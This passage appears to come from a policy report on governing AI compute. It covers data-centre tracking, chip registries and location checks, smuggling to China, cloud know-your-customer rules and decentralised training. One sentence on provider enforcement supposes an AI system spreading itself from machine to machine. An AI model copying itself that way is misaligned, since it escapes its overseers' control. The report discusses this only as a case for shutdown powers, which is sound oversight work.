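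When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 large US sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that they accounted for about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents (each the computing speed of one H100) delivered worldwide, or around 15%. Pilz and colleagues had covered about the same share of world compute eight months earlier, but with 500 systems. The 13 sites averaged more than 190,000 H100-equivalents each, nearly twice the size at which the 2024 US rule would have required a report. The database has since grown, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger site in China, but no updated share of world compute seems to be public.

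Satellite images are better evidence of power than of compute. xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. At that rate, the 691 megawatts at Prometheus could run about 460,000 chips of the H100 generation. But Pilz and colleagues find that compute per watt in leading clusters grows about 1.34 times a year, so a site with chips two years newer would have about 1.8 times the compute, equal to about 830,000 H100s. An outsider who doesn't know which chips are inside could be wrong by almost a factor of two. Anyone with the chip maker's delivery records could quickly check.

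The images also don't show who owns the chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that its separate ownership estimates had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the "other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts the error at about 1 million H100-equivalents, 5% of the estimated total and as much computing power as ten clusters at the old American threshold. Epoch AI also generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them, so one entry might contain several clusters in the legal sense.

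A government could build on existing satellite tracking of data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method lacks detailed instructions for reading the images, but that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model. A regulator could subscribe to that model and combine it with utility records that outsiders can't see.

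These methods only detect clusters well above the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as 120 American households use. Sixteen H100s in two servers draw only about 20 kilowatts. Ansari thinks rough power monitoring could be deployed today and notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But no published study has measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

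### Following a chip from sale to scrap

A chip registry would keep track of individual chips, much as a vehicle registry keeps track of cars. Ansari mentions a proposal for an international agreement that relies partly on such registries. A working version would need roughly these steps:

1. The maker gives each chip a serial number and, on selling it, reports the number, buyer and destination to the authority.
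2. Server manufacturers and distributors, who often stand between the maker and the final owner, each report the next buyer.
3. The final owner reports the site where the chip is running.
4. If the owner resells the chip, both parties report the sale, and the seller stays responsible until the buyer confirms receipt.
5. When the chip fails or becomes obsolete, the owner sends it back to the maker or to an approved recycler, who confirms its destruction.

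With this information, officials could add up the chips at each site and see which sites exceed the threshold, even if nobody had declared a cluster there. If a maker has sold 5,000 chips to a company that reports only 2,000, officials could ask about the other 3,000.

Scrapping is probably the easiest step to abuse, since an owner could declare a working chip dead and sell it. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips reports scrapping 3% of them each year. If all those reports were false, it could supply 3,000 unregistered chips a year, enough for 187 clusters of 16. The maker or recycler who receives the chip should therefore confirm that it was scrapped.

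Chips sold before the registry began are a smaller problem than they look. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. If that continues, the existing total doubles at the same rate, so the share of world compute that predates the registry after $t$ months is

$$2^{-t/9}$$

This comes to half after nine months and about 6% after three years, even if nobody ever registers an old chip. The absolute amount would still be large, and anyone who wanted a small secret cluster would look for old chips.

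The United States already has part of such a system for some exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters don't need the licence if they meet certain reporting requirements. The Bureau should therefore receive either an application or a report for most of the advanced chips that lawfully enter these countries, but it has much less information about where the chips go afterwards.

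### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry contains the location that the owner has reported, and the owner may be lying. Signal delay offers a way to check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time $t$, the distance $d$ between the server and the chip satisfies

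$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Each millisecond of delay thus allows for at most 150 km of distance.

Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 315 km from a server in Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so if the claim is true, a signal might take 6 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back. Light can travel only 900 km each way in that time, so the chip must be within 900 km of Singapore. It could be in Sumatra or southern Thailand, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds even in a straight line at the speed of light.

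A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may just mean that the network is busy, so the server has to repeat the test and use the fastest reply. Forwarding the question to a chip in another country only adds delay. To cheat, an owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer near the server, which should be very difficult if the chip protects the key well.

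An owner can evade location checks much more simply by disconnecting the chip from the internet. A cluster can train a model without an outside connection, and the server's operator can't tell whether a chip that doesn't respond is in a Chinese data centre, in a warehouse or broken. Location checks therefore need a rule that owners must explain any long gap in responses, and a registry that identifies the owners.

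### The location bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require some check of this kind for exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. Rehman (2026), who quotes the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Department could choose between several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic audits. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law, so a cautious Department could comply with something fairly weak.

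In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

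Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November, it announced that some overseas clouds specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip were as fast as five H100s, that would be only about 3% of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for failing the checks. The technology seems to work when customers cooperate, but nobody has publicly tested it on uncooperative ones.

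By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had not yet released the final text and that Congress still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. The details could still change. A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues had described the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on selling top chips to China as permanent, but Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months.

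The Chip Security Act covers only chips abroad, so it would not produce a general cluster register. About three-quarters of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset was in the United States.

### Smuggled chips as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with criminal penalties for smugglers. The results are the best available evidence of how well a register would work against people determined to stay off it.

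Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, a bit less than half of the median estimate, though the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

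Other evidence suggests a problem of similar size, though all of it is indirect:

- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference would pay for about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. But two countries can classify or value the same shipment differently, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips.
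- CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS itself considers the data patchy and likely unreliable, and several sellers could have advertised the same chips.

An older study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, judged that smuggling was happening only "to a limited extent" but might grow. Smuggling has evidently grown since then, unless early observers missed most of it.

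Whether a register that missed this many chips would be good enough depends on its purpose. The 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 4% of the roughly 15 million worldwide, and a list of the other 96% would be very useful for domestic regulation. The same gap would be disastrous for a treaty that tries to prevent any secret training of advanced models. The server listings CNAS found offered about 1,200 chips on average, which is tiny by the standard of the American rule but 75 times the threshold in the draft treaty.

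Export controls also give people a stronger reason to hide chips than a register would in most countries. A Chinese buyer can't get the best American chips legally and will pay a premium for smuggled ones. An American company that only has to fill in a form gains little by hiding its cluster, unless it also wants to hide what it trains.

### What the authorities have established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a major customer of Nvidia. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after monitoring for suspicious chip sales. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. That same month, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice later took over the criminal investigation.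 On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled American goods and will normally not get one.

The official record contains no finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce justified the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. Neither Commerce nor the Department of Justice had announced charges against the company by the end of November. The 17 people the Department of Justice has charged with smuggling chips under the current administration were defendants in six other investigations.

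The remaining claims are allegations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState. News organisations have reported that US intelligence officials consider Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset, a claim Beijing denies. But MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays reports that officials disagree about the evidence and that the Attorney General has said investigators have reached no conclusion. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that Huang left in 2025, and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As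 Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

McGuire argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's purchases, because Commerce left out a provision that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, which seems right for the most advanced chips.

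A chip registry would have helped with part of this case. Inspectors could have arrived in June 2025 with a list of serial numbers and asked to see the chips. They may have done so using Nvidia's records, but the departments have not published what they found. A registry would also have shown whether Megaspeed's affiliates kept receiving chips, which is McGuire's question.

It would not have made the government act faster. Commerce knew the company's name, supplier and address, yet 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing. RedState quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that the decision belonged to Commerce.

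### Inspections and rewards for informants

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Short notice matters a great deal for a dealer with a few hundred chips, but less for the largest clusters, because nobody can quietly remove 50,000 chips over a weekend.

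Inspectors don't have to check every chip if they have a registry. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see $n$ chips at random, the chance that they discover at least one missing chip is about

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 10% of the chips are missing, inspectors who sample 30 have a 96% chance of discovering it. If 1% are missing, they need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. Two people could check that many in a day or two, but they would have to choose the serial numbers themselves and verify each chip's identity electronically, because otherwise the owner could show them dummies.

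Sampling can identify a company that lost its chips, but not who has them now. It also can't reveal chips that were never on the list. To find those, inspectors would have to count everything in the building or compare its power use with that of the declared equipment. Inspectors can only visit buildings they know about, in countries that let them in. The Megaspeed inspection needed Singapore's help. RedState reports that Singaporean investigators have complained of limited cooperation from Washington in tracing server shipments.

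Informants can help find unreported clusters, since somebody has to install the servers, repair them and pay the electricity bill. When penalties exceed $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who reported the securities fraud 10–30% of the money it collects. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar scheme for export controls in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act.

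Such rewards would probably work best against established companies that under-report their clusters, because these companies can pay a fine and many of their employees know roughly how many chips there are. A smuggler's shell company in Malaysia may have no assets left by the time anyone fines it, so a reward that depends on the fine could be worth nothing. Governments could instead pay informants a share of the value of recovered chips. Ten thousand H100s cost about $250 million, so a 1% reward would be $2.5 million, a lot of money for a technician. Within China, however, the United States could not seize the chips, and an informant would risk prison.

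## Making cloud providers identify their customers

A register of owners records who owns the chips, but the developer who trains a model on them may own none. In the mid-2020s, some Chinese companies went abroad to rent the American chips that export controls kept them from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this trade to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips. Even a perfect register would have listed those chips under the names of local data-centre companies. Under the American proposal of 2024, owners would also have reported only once a quarter, so a customer could have rented chips for 60 days and left between two reports.

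A know-your-customer duty starts with the compute provider because it deals with the customer directly. The duty can't replace a register of owners, because companies such as Google and Meta train models on their own chips, which leaves no outside customer to identify.

### From the order to the refusal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how the United States could require cloud providers to identify their customers, using the rules for banks as a model.

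The duty to identify customers would apply above a threshold of total computation. The suggested threshold is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Providers could apply it without looking at a customer's work, because they already bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and know how fast each chip is.

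A customer's total use builds up gradually, so a provider may not know at the outset who will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim reply that orders this large usually go through a sales team well in advance. For the rest, they propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and the provider would cut off any customer who reached it without passing the checks. They expect few customers to be near the threshold, since most need either far less compute or far more. That was a fair description of 2023, but dozens of models have since reached about GPT-4's scale, so more customers are probably near the threshold now.

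The identity check resembles the one a bank makes when a company opens an account. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors. It also gives the names, dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider compares these details with government registries, asks in general terms what the computing power is for, and looks into any plan to sublet it.

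After that, the provider would keep records of whom it served and whom it turned away, but report only customers who match a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile might include companies on a sanctions list, companies with strong links to a country of concern, and companies that can't explain where their money comes from. Egan and Heim also suggest including anyone who asks for much more computing power than today's leading models typically need. That criterion would cover the most ambitious American laboratories as well as suspicious newcomers, so "high-risk" is a poor label for it, but it would be useful if the government wants early warning of a big jump in capability.

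As a last step, providers would need a licence to serve companies on the Entity List above the threshold, and the government could order a provider to pause or end service to any customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, whereas an exported chip cannot be recalled and its new owner can pool it with others. They also worry that a ban would push Chinese developers towards domestic suppliers that American officials cannot monitor.

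### What a provider can see, and what it can do about it

Heim and colleagues widen the provider's job to four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, the provider protects the building and its computers so that nobody steals a customer's weights. This matters for every other rule about compute, because a thief who has the finished weights no longer needs a large cluster. As a record keeper, the provider stores high-level data on how much compute each customer used, so that investigators can trace a harmful system back to a real company after an incident.

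Verification is more active, because the provider confirms the customer's identity and checks claims about the work, such as a developer's statement that its training run stayed below a reporting threshold. As an enforcer, the provider limits or ends access, for instance when a developer lacks a required licence or an AI system starts spreading from machine to machine. Enforcement needs the most care because Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell computing power to companies that compete with their own AI products. A provider should probably need a government order before it stops a customer's training run, except in an emergency.

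How well a provider can verify anything depends on what it can observe without reading the customer's code or data:

| The provider can observe | It can infer | It can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and chip-hours | The most computation the customer could have done | How much of it went into one model |
| Number of chips and the network ordered | Whether the cluster suits large-scale training | Whether the customer is training a model on it |
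| Timing and volume of network traffic | Whether the work looks like training or like serving users | What data the customer is using |
| Bills and payments | Who pays | For whom the customer is working |

Network traffic helps distinguish training a model from running a service for the public. The chips in a training run exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, while a service handles many separate requests and is usually busier when its users are awake. But the distinction has become less clear because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. In this method, a model generates many answers and then learns from the good ones, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. Chip-hours are also an imperfect guide to a model's size. Egan and Heim note that experiments and false starts can bring a developer's total use to two to four times that of the final training run.

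Nobody can tell from outside measurements whether a model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues say that without direct access to a customer's code and data, providers can't currently verify what kind of data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now, it mostly makes it harder for providers to inspect customers' code and data.

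### The attempts to make it law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer. The identity check had no minimum size, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme. Providers would also have had to tell the Department within 15 days about foreign customers training models that exceeded Executive Order 14110's provisional threshold and could help with cyberattacks. The identity check rested on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, so it did not automatically lose its legal basis when he revoked Executive Order 14110 four years later. However, no final rule is known to have followed.

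California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, would have covered domestic customers too. It applied to operators of clusters capable of at least $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, generally one trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, regulates developers and does not place these requirements on cluster operators.

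Congress has concentrated on remote access from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security control the use of American chips over a network the way it controls their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill wouldn't require anyone to check a customer. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Bureau would decide later which items, countries and uses to cover. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. WilmerHale reported that the bill had not become law as of 18 November.

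Two other bills take different approaches. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, as Eastland reported. Its place in the annual defence bill gives it by far the best chance of the three bills to become law before the current Congress ends.

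The Bureau's November 2026 rule, issued without waiting for Congress, requires a licence when a supplier knows that companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries will get more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) from a foreign data centre. The draft treaty also uses TPP. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold.

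The data centre's customer checks must also show whether anyone in those countries owns or controls a customer indirectly. A data centre also needs permission if it starts serving such customers later, even years after buying the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

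The rule leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. On National Law Review's reading, a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia falls outside the rule. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered that company. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. A data centre would have to trust the customer's description of its system or inspect the software, because chip-hours don't show whether a system ranks videos or writes code.

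It is unclear whether the rule would survive a court challenge. In December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025), arguing for the Remote Access Security Act, said that the Bureau had "no authority to require a license" when somebody trains a model on rented chips. The Bureau now claims that it has this authority and that part of the restriction dates from 2023. On its reading, suppliers already needed a licence if a single Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia seems to have taken this claim seriously. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the company will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

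### An order for 2,000 chips

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. That is 2.88 million chip-hours, which would cost $7.2 million at an assumed price of $2.50 each. At the chips' rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the most computation the customer could do is

$$2{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 5.184 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.03 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

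At a realistic 40% utilisation, the actual total is about $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Rule or proposal | Line | This order | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, cluster size | 16 H100s | 2,000 H100s | Yes |
| Draft treaty, training limit | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes, after 15 days |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | 31.7 million TPP | Yes, for a Chinese customer in a foreign data centre |
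| January 2024 proposal, identity check | Any foreign account | One account | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | No |
| Egan and Heim | About $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | No |
| January 2024 proposal, report on training | $10^{26}$ FLOP | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | No |
| SB 1047, customer check | Enough to train a $10^{26}$ FLOP model | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | No |

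The SB 1047 threshold is so high that this customer would need the chips for about four years to reach it. The EU threshold is much closer, and the provider's estimate could fall on either side of it. Multiplying chip-hours by rated speed gives a figure just above $10^{25}$, while assuming 40% utilisation gives less than half of that. A customer who used 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would cross the threshold. A rule for providers should therefore say which calculation to use. Rated speed is probably the better choice, since the provider can calculate the total from the invoice and the customer can't dispute it. Some customers who turn out to have stayed below the threshold would then have their identity checked unnecessarily.

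### Divided orders and borrowed names

A customer can stay below a capacity threshold by splitting an order between providers or by renting fewer chips for longer. A Chinese customer who wants these 2,000 chips could rent 667 from each of three unconnected foreign data centres. Each would then provide about 10.6 million units of processing performance, which is under the November rule's limit. The customer could also rent 757 chips in one place for 159 days instead of 60, because the limit applies to capacity, however long the rental lasts. A threshold in total FLOP, like Egan and Heim's, would catch the longer rental because chip-hours add up, but it would miss the split order unless the providers shared information.

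Splitting an order makes training harder, since ordinary methods work poorly across three separate sites. The November rule also counts "linked" data centres that share work as one system, though it isn't obvious how an operator would find out that a customer had connected its chips to someone else's.

Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about their customers. American antitrust law may restrict this between competitors, so they ask the government for guidance and note that it has already accepted similar sharing about cybersecurity threats. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would catch a customer who places orders with three providers under one name, but it would miss one who orders through three different companies unless the lists also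 included beneficial owners. It might be simpler for every provider to report large orders to the authority, which could do the matching itself, but the government would then hold records on many harmless customers.

Shell companies, which hide their real owners, are therefore the harder problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of beneficial owners, which opened in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers can no longer rely on the register to identify who owns the American shell companies that a foreign buyer would probably use. The November rule extends the checks to indirect owners, and Katten notes that it also covers customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. That closes a loophole in the rules, but the provider still can't see whom a model is intended for. The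 source of a customer's money may be a better clue than the names of its directors, since registering a company costs only a few hundred dollars. A new firm with three employees and $7 million should be able to explain where the money came from.

Few customers buy this much computing power, so officials could also investigate some of them directly, as Egan and Heim suggest. Visiting a customer's office would quickly expose many shell companies.

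### Providers abroad

If only American providers check their customers, customers who want secrecy can use foreign ones. Egan and Heim concede that if the United States acts alone, American companies could lose business and the scheme could eventually weaken. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. If persuasion failed, the United States could threaten to withhold chips.

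Under the November rule, an operator in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips has to ask its customers questions that Malaysian law may not require. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) says that exporters should obtain and keep records of these checks. This pressure works as long as data centres need American chips. It has much less effect on a provider that uses Huawei's chips or already has all the chips it wants. The scheme is also hard to apply to peer-to-peer markets, where many small owners rent out their own machines, because there may be no single provider who knows the customer.

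### Privacy and cost

A customer-identification scheme does not have to reveal what customers are working on. Egan and Heim would have providers rely on chip-hours, cluster types and similar facts already in the order, and they warn that industry would resist anything more intrusive. Even this information can be sensitive, because a competitor could infer from a list of large orders roughly who is about to train a new model and how big it will be. The authority would therefore have to protect the information as carefully as a register of clusters.

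The cost should be small for customers of this size. If a thorough check took $20,000 of staff time, it would add about 0.3% to the bill for the 2,000 chips. The Commerce Department's broader 2024 proposal would require checks on every foreign account, even that of a student in Ghana who rents one chip for an afternoon. Providers would learn almost nothing about large-scale training from checking such small customers.

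### What happened when banks did this

Banks have had to identify customers and report suspicious ones for decades. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with rules against financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The federal budget proposal for 2024 included only $229 million and 350 staff for FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that oversees the system.

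The checks have had modest results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. That figure understates what the checks achieve, because it leaves out criminals who never tried to use a bank and cases that investigators solved with bank records. But a great deal of money still gets past institutions legally required to look for it.

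Compute providers have an easier task than banks in one respect, because they have fewer customers to check. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a huge number of people and businesses handle that much cash. An order for thousands of AI chips costs millions and takes weeks to fulfil, so a provider can spend days checking a single customer. But missing one customer could do more harm than a bank does by missing one drug dealer, because that customer could train exactly the model that the scheme was meant to catch.

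Some bank customers also learned to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold by making several smaller deposits on different days or at different banks, and Congress eventually made this a crime in itself. A compute rule could likewise make it a crime to split orders to avoid a check. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which might be difficult when a developer can say that no single provider had enough chips.

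The banks' early history is probably the most useful part of the comparison. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and most banks largely ignored them. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports increased sharply across the industry. The same fine would be about 7% of the price of the 60-day order, so a regulator would have to fine compute providers considerably more to get the same response.

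## Training spread across many small sites and volunteers

Registers of clusters and identity checks at cloud companies work best when a developer trains a model in one place. Distributed training uses hardware at several sites, joined by ordinary long-distance networks, to train one model. A large company can use it to combine its own data centres, and strangers can use it to pool chips that they own or rent separately, which this section calls a pooled run. Pooled runs are still tiny compared with the leading AI companies' training runs, but they now produce usable models, so regulators have to decide who would be responsible for a pooled run.

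### Why training normally needs one fast network

The simplest way to train on many machines is to give each one a copy of the model and a different batch of examples. Each machine works out how every weight should change to reduce the error on its batch. The machines then average these changes, called gradients, and all make the same update before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips exchange updates several times per second.

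A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. If machines exchanged the gradients as 32-bit numbers, each update would take

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32\ \text{bits}}{60 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 8\ \text{days}$$

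The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training would last around 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines are a further problem, because in ordinary training one broken machine holds up all the others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's largest Llama 3 model, whose training on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace a faulty machine with an identical spare, but a volunteer who switches off a computer may never come back.

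### Training alone and combining the results

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, $\theta$.
2. Site $r$ trains alone on its own data for $H$ steps and ends up with different weights, $\theta_r$.
3. It sends the others the difference, $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$.
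4. All $R$ sites average the differences and make the same update:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \times \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. With $H = 500$, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality.

Later versions also compress what the sites send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, at very low precision. It kept the remainder and added it to the next round's difference. This cut each transmission from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Sites trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

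The method becomes less efficient as sites are added, because their models drift apart between rounds. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites suggests they would need six times the compute of a single cluster to match its quality.

Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, splits a model into stages and places them on different machines, so no contributor needs enough memory for the whole model. It compresses the intermediate results passed between stages by a factor of about 100.

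### The largest public runs

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, in 2024. Up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, took part at a time, and participants needed approval. The model was weak. Lidin and colleagues measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, at 32.7%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%.

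More than 800 machines generated answers used to train INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion weights. This work is easier to spread out because machines can generate answers independently. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point to benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether spreading out the work caused this. Its developer, Prime Intellect, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on centralised hardware.

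Covenant-72B was a much bigger success. The company Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 in an average round, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model has 72.7 billion weights and took $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, but lower on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data make these comparisons imprecise.

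Pluralis Research then used Agora to train Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026. The run lasted 40 days, and 330 machines contributed, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

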